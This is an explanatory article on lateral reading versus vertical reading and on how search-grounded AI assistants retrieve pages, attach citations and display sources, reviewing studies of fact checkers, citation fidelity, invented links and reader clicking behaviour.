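# Lateral reading and AI search answers: do cited sources get checked?

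## What lateral reading is and how it differs from vertical reading

Lateral reading is a way of judging an unfamiliar web page by leaving it. The reader opens new browser tabs and uses other sites to find out whether the person or organization behind the page is trustworthy. Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by its look, its "About" text, its references or its argument. The names describe the reader's movement on the screen, either sideways across browser tabs or up and down a single page.

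People developed both lateral and vertical reading on ordinary web pages. They now also find web pages through search-grounded assistants, which are chatbots and search features that retrieve pages and write a single answer from them, usually with links. Readers see the cited pages only if they open them. Some open a page to check whether the answer reported it correctly, while others want to know whether its publisher is reliable, which requires a different kind of checking.

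### What fact checkers did differently

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, studied how skilled people judge information online. They chose ten historians with doctorates, because historians question the origin of documents for a living, and ten fact checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organizations, who do most of their work on a screen. They also studied 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates, all of whom reported spending at least four hours online every day.

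Each participant worked through six tasks on a laptop in about 45 minutes, using live websites and thinking aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. At the start of every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could stay on the page, open new tabs or go elsewhere, as they normally would, so those who stayed on the page did so by choice.

One task used two articles about school bullying from organizations with similar names, the American College of Pediatricians and the American Academy of Pediatrics. The Academy had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The College, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, had an estimated 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee. Its article advised schools against treating any particular group of students as especially at risk of bullying. A reader who did not know the College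 could easily miss that this advice was aimed largely at programs to protect gay students.

Participants had up to five minutes per site. The researchers gave two points for a specific and correct account of the organization, one for a vague or undecided account, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two organizations as equally trustworthy. On the College's site the fact checkers averaged 2.0, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact checker considered the Academy more reliable. Historians often called both sites reliable, and 60 percent of the students chose the College.

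Checker C, as Wineburg and McGrew call him, spent eight seconds on the College's page before leaving it. He typed the organization's name into Google and opened its Wikipedia entry, where he read that it was a socially conservative association that began as a protest against the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The entry linked to a Boston Globe story and to critical pieces from two civil rights organizations. After a minute and twenty seconds he returned to the bullying article and now saw the significance of a phrase in its abstract about not singling out groups. He remarked that he would never have known this from the article alone. He reached his judgment in less than two minutes and spent most of that time on other pages.

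Wineburg and McGrew call this first step taking bearings, after the hiker who consults a compass before walking into an unfamiliar forest. Readers do this to find out what kind of site they are on before reading further. Lateral reading is the usual way to do it, but not the only one. Two of the checkers began with the College's "About Us" page, and one historian worked out the group's leanings from its "Resources" tab, which linked to Focus on the Family, an evangelical organization he already knew.

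Most of the others read vertically. Seven of the ten historians never took bearings. Nine of the 25 students never left the College's landing page, and those who did leave took 100 seconds on average, compared with 32 for the checkers. The page looked like a scientific source, with an abstract, a doctor's name, a logo and an address ending in .org. Seven historians commented on its references, and several said they trusted the site more because it cited real journals, though they had learned almost nothing about its publisher. Six of the ten references were to real journals, and the other four led to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group.

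Another task sent participants to an article on minimumwage.com warning that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States. The site's "About" page named its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, and described it as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, was behind both the site and the institute, but neither website mentioned the firm.

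Checker A looked at the article for six seconds, read the "About" page, then opened the institute's site and called its description of itself "profoundly not helpful." Next she searched for the institute by name, skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about front groups and public relations. The entry quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign of an office. She confirmed the quotation by following its citation to a public radio story, and had her answer in a little over two minutes.

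| Average result | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score on the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score on minimumwage.com before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the institute | 51 seconds | 220 seconds | 318 seconds |
| Time to find Berman, among those who did | 205 seconds | 360 seconds | 419 seconds |
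| Share who found Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |

After five minutes, the researchers told anyone who had not found the institute that another person or organization paid for the site, and gave them three more minutes to find out who. Six historians and four-fifths of the students needed this hint, so the students' time of 318 seconds mostly measures how soon they found the institute after being told to look. Before the hint, 80 percent of the students had spent no time looking into who was behind the site.

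Leaving the page did not guarantee an answer either. Historian K opened a new tab about a minute into the task, but she searched only for the site's name and got a full page of results published by the organization itself. Adding "conservative" to the search did not help. She gave up and returned to the site to assess its research, which was work she knew how to do.

Wineburg and McGrew use the term click restraint for the habit of scanning search results, including their addresses and the short passages beneath them, before choosing one. It was clearest in a third task, which asked participants to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teacher tenure. Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds on the results page, skipped the first three results, which all belonged to the plaintiffs' side, and opened three news reports and a Wikipedia entry.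 Although fact checkers were faster at evaluating unfamiliar sites, they were the slowest group on this task, averaging 128 seconds against 102 for the students. They scored 3.6 out of 4 for finding the answer in sound sources and confirming it, while the students scored 2.3.

Ten fact checkers are a weak basis for claims about expertise in general. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*, Wineburg called the group "the opposite of a random sample," since the researchers had sought out people they expected to do well. He and McGrew concede that small samples exaggerate differences, that other websites might have produced other results, and that people may behave oddly when they are watched and timed. The scoring is also open to question because the researchers wrote the scales themselves. On the minimum-wage scale, nobody could score above zero without finding the institute,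 so a reader who stayed on the page and refuted its economic arguments would have scored zero. The checkers also knew which way outlets lean and how search engines order their results, and the study cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of leaving the page.

But part of the case for lateral reading doesn't depend on the averages. Neither website named Berman and Company, so even a careful reader could not have discovered the firm from either one. The College is a weaker example because it stated its positions openly elsewhere on its own site, and Wineburg thought them extremely easy to see. A patient vertical reader could have found them, though most of the historians had not after ten minutes.

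### Why checklists keep readers on the page

Schools and libraries have long taught vertical reading, often with checklists. The best known is CRAAP, which stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Blakeslee (2004) presented it to fellow librarians in *The CRAAP Test*. *Evaluating Information* (2010), a handout from her library, the Meriam Library at California State University, Chico, sets out the test as 25 questions. Only two plainly involve consulting other sources. One asks whether the reader has looked at a variety of sources, and the other asks whether another source or personal knowledge can verify any of the information. Most of the rest concern things a reader can find on the page, such as dates, working links, contact details, spelling, tone and the ending of the web address.

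The handout includes a question about who sponsors the site, but no guidance on where to find the answer. The obvious place to look is the site's own description of itself, which on minimumwage.com leads to a nonprofit research institute. The article there also links to the New York Times, and the site has a section of research reports. A student who followed the checklist in good faith could tick off most of its items.

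Ziv and Bene (2022), in *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age*, attribute the weakness of vertical reading to who controls the evidence. A site's owner chooses its design, address and "About" text, and has an incentive to choose ones that inspire trust, whether or not the site deserves it. This is easy to do, but the owner has much less control over what other people publish about the site. Ziv and Bene also note that vertical reading originated in print, when sources were scarce and it made sense to examine each one closely. Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, traces the CRAAP criteria to a 1978 tool for selecting library materials. On the web, close examination is the wrong first step, because readers spend several minutes on a page before they know whether it deserves that time.

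Between May 2019 and April 2020, Ziv and Bene examined the advice that 50 American colleges and universities gave students online. They found checklists at 48 of them. Twenty-eight mixed checklists with advice to look elsewhere and gave little guidance on when to use which. Only Rowan University and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, consistently told students to look outside the page first. Ziv and Bene had no data on how many students read or followed any of this advice, so their survey is evidence about teaching materials but provides little evidence about students' habits.

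They object to the sequence, since close reading is still the right tool once a reader knows that a source merits the time. Wineburg calls the step before close reading critical ignoring. SIFT, a four-step routine that Caulfield devised and some universities teach, likewise puts the outside search early. In Peterkin's *Digital literacy in the AI era (Part 1)* (2025), the transcript of a live podcast, Wineburg describes the website of a life sciences institute that offers scientific reports and a peer-reviewed journal. A reader who inspects the scientific advisers will be reassured, but one who leaves the site and searches for the institute's name will learn within seconds, he says, that soft-drink, candy and agricultural companies fund it.

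### Four things that checking a source can mean

Writers do not all define "lateral reading" the same way. Wineburg and McGrew describe it as learning more about both a site and its claims. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, include three moves: investigating the source, finding the original version of a claim or image, and looking for trusted coverage of the same topic. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, a study of Swedish students, uses the term for examining the sender, examining the evidence and comparing independent sources. Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, also includes checking whether the sources in a text exist and whether the text represents them accurately.

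The broad usage does little harm in a classroom, where the advice is to do all of it. It causes trouble when the question is what people do with a cited answer, because a reader may well do one of these things and none of the others. Four acts need separate names:

- A support check is opening a cited page to see whether it contains what the answer attributes to it.
- Vertical reading is judging a page from within.
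- Lateral reading, in the narrow sense, is leaving a page to learn from other sites who is behind it and whether it deserves trust.
- Corroboration is looking for other independent sources on the same claim, whoever published the first one.

People can also read an AI assistant's answer vertically, but the answer gives them few clues to whether it is accurate. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) report asking a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. The chatbot said that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died, but nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died. Only someone who already knew the history would have found the answer odd, so Wineburg and Ziv advise students to leave the chatbot and search the wider web.

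Adding references to an AI answer does not remove the difficulty. Laflen asked Google's Gemini for a paper, with real sources, arguing that buildings should not have stairs. Gemini gave three references to well-known organizations. Only one, a World Health Organization report on disability, existed as written, and it does not argue against stairs. A quick search would expose the two false references, but a reader would have to check whether the real report supports the claim to discover that it had been misused. Laflen allows that invented references may become rarer, but chatbots could still misreport real sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots that researchers had told to cite their sources averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 links per response. How often a chatbot cited sources did not predict how accurate its answers were or how well its sources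 supported them.

An invented example shows what a reader can learn from each of the four acts. Someone asks a search-grounded assistant whether a humidifier in the bedroom prevents colds. The assistant answers that running one at night cuts winter colds by about 40 percent and links to a page from the "Home Air Council."

A support check takes one click and a little reading. On the council's page, the 40 percent figure applies only to homes with very dry air, a condition the assistant left out. This is a failure of fidelity, the match between the answer's sentence and the cited page. The reader had to open the page to notice it.

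Reading the same page vertically, the reader finds a tidy layout, a doctor's name, a dozen references and an "About" text that describes an independent nonprofit. A careful reader might also notice that the figure comes from a survey of 60 households that reported their own colds, with no comparison group. An expert might need nothing more, but even an expert who reads this way sees only what the council chose to publish.

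Lateral reading begins when the reader opens a new tab and searches for the council by name. A trade magazine reports that three humidifier manufacturers set it up and fund it. The claim could still be true, but the page now looks like an unsuitable source for a health question. In *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, a set of slides from the group that grew out of the Stanford research, Breakstone applies the fact checkers' question about websites, "Who is behind the information?", to AI. For a cited answer, the useful reply is the publisher of each cited page, because the company that runs the assistant is the same whether the answer is good or bad.

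To corroborate the claim, the reader stops investigating the council and searches for information on humidifiers and colds. A public health agency and a review of clinical trials both report no clear effect. Of the four acts, this one bears most directly on whether the claim is true, but it depends on the sources being independent. Ten shops repeating the council's figure would add no evidence, much as Historian K's page of results showed her only what the organization wanted people to read.

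Clicking a citation is not yet lateral reading. The click takes the reader to a page that the assistant selected, where the reader may do a support check, read vertically or just glance at the page. If the assistant had copied the council's sentence with its condition intact, a reader doing a support check would have found nothing wrong, but would not have learned who pays for the council.

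## How a search-grounded assistant turns web pages into a cited answer

Before a reader can click a citation, the assistant decides whether the question needs a search. If it does, the assistant turns the question into queries, retrieves pages, selects passages from them, writes an answer and attaches links to some of its sentences. Companies describe these steps in their manuals, and in 2026 researchers measured them in widely used products. The reader mostly sees the final step and loses information useful for judging sources at each earlier one.

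### One question from query to cited sentence

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, includes a record of a search for the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Claude sends the query "claude shannon birth date." The search returns the address and title of Shannon's Wikipedia page, the date it was last updated, and its content in encrypted form. Claude then writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches the Wikipedia address and a short quotation from the page to the sentence.

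Anthropic limits such quotations to 150 characters. This one gives Shannon's full name and his dates of birth and death, then breaks off partway through a list of his professions. It supports the date but not the town, so a reader would have to open the page to confirm Petoskey.

Google's guide for programmers using its Gemini models includes a similar record for the question "Who won the euro 2024?" Gemini ran two queries and used two sources, Al Jazeera and UEFA, European football's governing body. The record links the sentence about Spain's 2–1 win over England to Al Jazeera alone, and the next sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, to both sources. Google leaves programmers to decide how to display these connections, so the product's layout determines whether readers can see which source goes with which sentence.

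Both examples are much simpler than a typical search. The Shannon record lists one result, while real searches usually return dozens of pages that the reader never sees.

### Whether to search, and for what

According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers from its training when the facts are settled. In practice, assistants differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' prompts to a recent model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

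Searching did not always improve the answer. On prompts each model had chosen to search for, an automated judge scored GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. The judge came within one point of the human raters' median in only 67 percent of 30 test cases, so Claude's small drop may mean little.

AI Overviews, the summaries on Google's ordinary results page, appear for only some searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an Overview for 13.7 percent of them. More than half of the queries were about sports, so the overall rate may not hold for everyday searches. Queries that began with a question word produced an Overview 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the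 rest. The rate was 7.5 percent for politics and 26.6 percent for health. Google says it holds back on sensitive topics but does not publish its criteria, so readers cannot tell why some questions get an Overview and others do not.

The assistant rarely searches for the reader's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after seeing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025." It may also add the user's approximate location or facts from saved memories, such as that the user is vegan. Google's guide for website owners describes how AI Overviews and AI Mode run several related queries at once, which the company calls query fan-out. A question about fixing a weedy lawn might lead to one search for the best herbicides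 and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed this rewriting by recording the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser during each answer. They used 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and asked each one 20 times on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant between March and July 2026. They also ran smaller sets on GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.06 and 1.45 queries per answer, while GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.82 over about three rounds of searching. In the runs where the queries were visible, neither GPT-5.3 nor GPT-5.5 searched for the user's exact question. About two-thirds of their runs on Chinese questions searched only in English.

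The wording of a search shapes which sources it finds, as Historian K's search for the minimum-wage site showed. She could see her query and try another, but someone who asks ChatGPT a question in Chinese may not know that all of its sources came from an English search.

### Which pages come back

In the donated conversations, the searches behind an answer returned from an average of 14 pages for DeepSeek to 41 for Grok. The most common sites in the results also differed. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only in DeepSeek's. The search engine can also depend on the user's subscription. For example, according to OpenAI's help page for business and university accounts, queries from those accounts may be sent to Microsoft's Bing.

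Some pages are never available for the assistant to select. Google requires a site to be included in its generative search features before those features can show it, and OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler. If a well-known medical journal is missing from an answer, the reader cannot tell whether the assistant had access to it and didn't select it, or had no access to it.

The same question can also bring back different pages each time. Over 20 runs, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 distinct pages per question. About 45 percent appeared in only one run, and fewer than 8 percent appeared in 14 or more. Publishers varied somewhat less than pages, because repeated searches often found different pages on the same site. Two people who compare their answers may therefore find different links under similar sentences and be unable to tell whether either set is better.

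### From passages to sentences

An assistant works from passages as well as whole pages. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run a small program that filters the search results before it reads them. This lowers computing costs, but Claude then writes its answer without seeing some of the retrieved text.

A passage can also lose the context that its publisher gave it, such as a label marking an article as opinion or a warning two paragraphs down. The humidifier answer, for example, dropped the condition about dry air. Readers who judge a page vertically rely on such details.

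Disagreement between sources can disappear in the same way. Xu and colleagues found an Overview that gave only 2024 as the year of *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature film as a director. One cited page, from Netflix, agreed, but another, from The Hollywood Reporter, gave 2023. Such conflicts affected 1.4 percent of the 98,020 claims that the researchers checked. Because they compared only cited pages, they would have missed any uncited page that disagreed with the answer.

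Amani and colleagues also broke answers into separate claims and checked whether the retrieved pages supported each one. The link right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the assistant and the test. Other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in search results that the answer did not cite. At least 15 percent had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from the model's training.

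On ChatGPT, claims supported by the adjacent link averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.33 for claims that relied on uncited results and 2.84 for claims with no support. The uncited pages were therefore not much worse as evidence. But a reader who opens every link in the answer won't find them, and may conclude that the assistant invented a claim it took from a real page.

### Which pages get a link

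The number of links bears little relation to the number of pages retrieved. These are the averages for answers that used web search in the donated conversations:

| Assistant | Pages in search results per answer | Links per answer | Share of retrieved pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

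Citing a small share of retrieved pages is not necessarily a fault, since many search results are repetitive or irrelevant. The share can also vary for the same company's models. In the 1,000-prompt test, which used the companies' programming interfaces instead of their consumer apps, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5 percent of the pages it retrieved and gave 5.7 links per answer. The test used different models and questions from the donated conversations, so it does not show how much of the difference in results came from the app. AI Overviews had more links, with a median of eight and a range from 1 to 32.

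ChatGPT's server data also show supporting pages, which the table omits and which ChatGPT can attach to a reference in addition to the main pages it retrieves. GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 23.5 main pages and cited 6.5 pages, while GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved 73.5 and cited 7.8. The two settings answered different sets of questions, but the extra searching seems to have produced many more unseen pages and only about one more citation. Jiang and colleagues counted a supporting page as cited whenever ChatGPT selected its reference, even if the page had no separate link on the screen. Readers may therefore see fewer than 6.5 links, and these counts are not comparable with the 13.3 percent in the table.

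Position in the search results only partly predicted which pages ChatGPT cited. When one cited and one uncited page were picked at random from the same GPT-5.5 answer, the cited page ranked higher about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. ChatGPT still cited 19 percent of the pages ranked below fifteenth. Longer passages had a similar advantage. About 17 percent of cited passages had at least 500 characters, compared with 2 percent of uncited ones. Jiang and colleagues caution that length may simply reflect the type of source. Pages that kept appearing across repeated runs were also more likely to be cited.

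Using Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity, Amani and colleagues found that the sites the assistants cited were generally more popular than the rest of the results. They describe the cited sites as more authoritative, but popularity is a poor measure of reliability. On the 0-to-1 credibility scale that Xu and colleagues used, based on ratings by experts and the public, Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407. Yet Facebook was the third most cited site in AI Overviews, after YouTube and Wikipedia.

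That credibility scale gives better evidence of careful selection. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, while the ordinary results on the same pages averaged 0.611. But the scale covered only 60 percent of the cited links and 49 percent of the ordinary results, and many of the links it left out led to social platforms or companies' own sites. It also scores whole sites, so it can't show whether a particular page suits the question.

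### How links come to be made up

A language model can generate a web address instead of copying one from a search result. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that 7 percent of the citations from GPT-4o models did not appear in their search logs. Amani and colleagues found almost the same share for GPT-4o in the donated conversations but only 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2, so newer versions of ChatGPT rarely add links from outside their search results.

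*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. It counted a link as made up if the link did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, between 3 and 13 percent of each model's links were made up. The highest rate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Rao and colleagues suggest that such a system may combine parts of real addresses into a plausible new one. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, perhaps because it linked only to pages it had visited. The researchers could not inspect either system to confirm these explanations.

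Amani and colleagues used a similar test on real conversations and found lower rates. About 2 percent of the links that ChatGPT took from its search results appeared to be invented, compared with 1 percent of those it added from elsewhere. The higher rate for search results is odd, because a page that a search engine returned probably existed. Some of the 2 percent may be real pages that disappeared before the archive copied them, in which case the true rate of invented links is lower.

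Companies can fix much of the broken-link problem by testing links before showing them. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool to test links, its share of broken links fell from 16 percent to 0.6 percent. A working link may still not support the sentence beside it, as *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found for many AI-written research reports.

### What a page of ordinary results leaves to the reader

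An ordinary results page is also selective, because a ranking system puts some pages first and others out of sight. But it shows several candidates together, with their titles, addresses and short passages, and the reader has to choose one. Checker D could skip the plaintiffs' pages in the Vergara results and open news reports instead. If an assistant had given him one sentence with links only to the plaintiffs' pages, he could still have recognized the publishers, but he would not have seen the news reports.

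AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results, but 29.8 percent of the sites they cited were not among the first-page results for the same search. Readers who scroll down therefore can't always see how a cited source ranked against the others.

The assistant may already have done part of the reader's work. It has looked beyond a single page, often across several publishers, which is a start on corroboration, and it may have screened out weak sources. Google says it applies a higher standard for reliable sources on topics such as health and money, and the credibility scores suggest that some screening happens.

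Lateral reading in the narrow sense requires a search about the publisher, but the documented queries about Shannon, CCR8 drugs and weedy lawns all concern the subject of the question. Some of ChatGPT's searches do target a particular publisher's site. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of queries that used a command to restrict results to one site rose from 25 percent in the first round to 55 percent in later ones. ChatGPT could be going straight to a trusted source, or it could be reading more of what an unfamiliar organization publishes about itself, as Historian K did. Jiang and colleagues did not report which was more common.

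For the humidifier question, an assistant would probably search for humidifiers and colds. The trade magazine's report on who funds the Home Air Council might never appear in the results, and if it did, the answer might not cite it. The reader would see the same link to the council whether the assistant had looked into its funding or not.

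## How the display of sources affects hovering and clicking

The layout of an AI answer determines what readers learn about its sources before clicking. One layout may print the publisher's name beside the sentence, while another shows only a small number. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers varied these displays and recorded what people hovered over and clicked.

### What readers can see without a click

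In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined how nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, displayed their sources in July 2025. All nine put markers in the answer's text. Six also listed sources in a sidebar, five at the end of the answer, and two at the top. Seven showed a preview when the reader hovered over a reference.

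Readers can learn little about a source from its marker alone. A number doesn't identify the publisher, and a site's icon helps only people who recognize it. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) compared four layouts that added the same details on a small card: the page's title, the site's domain name and icon, and a snippet of text. The layouts differed in where the card appeared and what the reader had to do to see it.

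| Layout | What the reader sees at first | How the reader reaches the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Markers in the text and a closed "Used Sources" button | Click the button to open the list |
| Hover card | Markers in the text | Rest the pointer on a marker |
| Footer | Markers in the text and every card below the answer | Scroll to the end |
| Sidebar | Markers in the text and cards level with them at the side | Look to the side |

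For the humidifier answer, even the full card would show only the Home Air Council's web address, a title and a sentence about colds. A reader might notice that the publisher was unfamiliar, which is a good reason to look it up. But everything on the card comes from the page and its owner, so reading the card is a brief form of vertical reading and would not reveal that manufacturers fund the council.

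### Many hovers and few clicks

He and Liu recruited 394 American adults, balanced by gender and among conservatives, moderates and liberals. They randomly assigned each person one of the four layouts or a version of the assistant with no visible sources. Each participant then wrote an essay of at least 50 words on one of three disputed questions: whether the US government should regulate social media more strictly to curb misinformation, whether it should provide universal health care, or whether doctors should be allowed to make heritable changes to human genes. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with the assistant, which ran on a Perplexity model that searched the web. He and Liu told them to use credible and accurate information but did not require them to open any sources.

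Participants hovered over source cards an average of 26.7 times with the footer, 24.0 with the sidebar, 5.2 with hover cards and 3.8 with the collapsible list. Clicks were rare in every layout, ranging from an average of 0.32 per person with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list, and most participants never clicked a source.

The gap in hovering probably overstates the difference in attention. Footer and sidebar cards stay on the screen, so the pointer can cross them by accident on its way to the essay. People open a hover card by pointing at a marker in the text, and the figure of 5.2 counts only hovers over the card itself.

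He and Liu suggest that hover cards led to fewer clicks because people could see the source's details without leaving the answer. The averages fit this explanation, but the paper gives no significance test for the difference in clicks, and a few frequent clickers could produce a gap of half a click per person. The regressions do not test this explanation either, because they include hovers and clicks only as control variables. Their outcomes are people's ratings of the assistant and changes in people's knowledge, interest and opinions.

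A follow-up study, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), provides better evidence. Its 372 participants worked with the same four layouts and topics and had to cite at least four different sources in their essays.

| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over markers | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
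| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total time reading sources | 69 seconds | 23 seconds | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

This time, He and Liu tested the differences for statistical significance. People with the collapsible list opened sources significantly more often than people with any other layout. The hover-card group again opened the fewest, which supports the idea that previews replace some visits.

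It is less clear how much checking the previews replaced. Readers with a collapsible list had to open the list or click a marker to see where the marker led, and about nine in ten source visits in that group came from clicks on markers. Some of those readers may have only wanted to identify the source, which a hover card lets them do without a visit. Total reading time divided by the number of visits was about 15 seconds for the collapsible list and 18 to 20 seconds for the other displays, which is long enough to look for a figure but not to read most articles.

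Requiring participants to cite sources did not ensure that they read them. Those with hover cards each cited at least four different sources but opened a source only 1.2 times on average, so they never opened most of the pages they cited.

### What the layouts did to opinions and essays

In the first experiment, the sidebar increased people's agreement with their topic's claim (for example, that the government should provide universal health care). No other layout significantly affected agreement. Sources that stay on screen may make an answer more persuasive even when hardly anyone opens them.

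The size of this effect is uncertain because the regression also let it vary with the number of citations. If He and Liu entered the number of citations as a plain count, the sidebar's coefficient of 1.89 is the estimated effect for an answer with no citations. The estimate would then fall by 0.06 with each citation and reach zero at about 31. This decline was not statistically significant, and He and Liu conclude that the effect does not depend on having many citations. But participants in the follow-up saw about 26 citations each, where the estimated effect would be small.

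The same calculation gives the opposite pattern for self-reported learning. With few citations, people who had the sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources. The estimated difference becomes positive at about 24 citations. Layout made little difference to how people rated the assistant. In the models of those ratings, four of the 48 coefficients for layout and citations were significant, and two or three would be expected by chance alone.

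In the follow-up, an AI model graded the essays for critical thinking. As the number of citations rose, the sidebar group's scores improved relative to the collapsible group's, especially for combining sources and relying on facts. The sidebar may help people keep track of many sources while they write. The grades do not measure whether participants checked any of the sources.

### Nine assistants and twelve students

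Ouyang and Narechania tested how people use references in real products. Twelve undergraduates used all nine assistants to answer questions such as why leaves change color in the fall. The researchers asked them to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention references.

Hover and click rates stayed below 25 percent for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Most satisfaction scores were nonetheless above 4 out of 5. Even people asked to judge accuracy mostly didn't hover over or click the references.

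A test with 12 students at one university cannot establish how common this is. The assistants also differed in their answers and in how many references they gave, so ChatGPT's lead may have been unrelated to its layout. Pointer records also don't capture checking done elsewhere, so a student who searched for the answer in another tab would look the same as one who believed it without checking.

Ouyang and Narechania also graded 1,517 references from the nine assistants, using the CRAAP checklist with up to four points for each of its five criteria. They opened each address to see whether the page existed. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, at 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan lowest, at 11.65. But the total combines very different qualities, so a recent, relevant source can score well despite a weak publisher. In their example, a personal blog post whose author had no formal credentials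 and gave too little evidence earned one point for authority and two for accuracy, but its total was 14, well above Hunyuan's average.

The ranking changes on authority alone. DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan had the three highest averages on that criterion, which is the closest to asking who is behind a page, so a reader who chose an assistant by its total score would not necessarily get better publishers.

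### Whether hovering counts as checking

A recorded hover shows where the pointer was, which is not always where the reader was looking. People can read a sidebar card without hovering over it, or move the pointer across one without noticing it. Ouyang and Narechania suggest eye tracking as a better measure of attention.

A deliberate hover can still be a small part of a check. It may reveal the publisher's name, and if the snippet quotes the relevant passage, the reader can compare it with the answer. This is a partial support check, limited to the words on the card. A snippet from the Home Air Council could include the 40 percent figure but leave out the condition about dry air. The preview would then reassure the reader about a sentence in the answer that misreports its source.

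Like clicking a citation, hovering is not lateral reading, even when it reveals the publisher's name.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

If having to leave the answer discourages people from reading sources, placing the source's text next to the answer should increase reading. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried this with 208 people in *Show me the evidence*. Each participant saw eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Two evidence documents were on the same screen, each in a box that opened with one click. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

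In the study by Warren and colleagues, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier experiments with links to outside pages, between 10 and 28 percent of people clicked. Easy access probably explains part of the difference, but the task may also contribute, since Warren and colleagues had asked people to check facts.

Written explanations led fewer participants to open every document. The share was 83 percent when the system gave only a verdict and a percentage, and 55 to 57 percent when it also explained how the evidence had affected its verdict or its certainty. As with hover cards, participants seem to have relied on a convenient summary instead of reading some of the source material.

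Participants accepted 73 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones. Because everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped them tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

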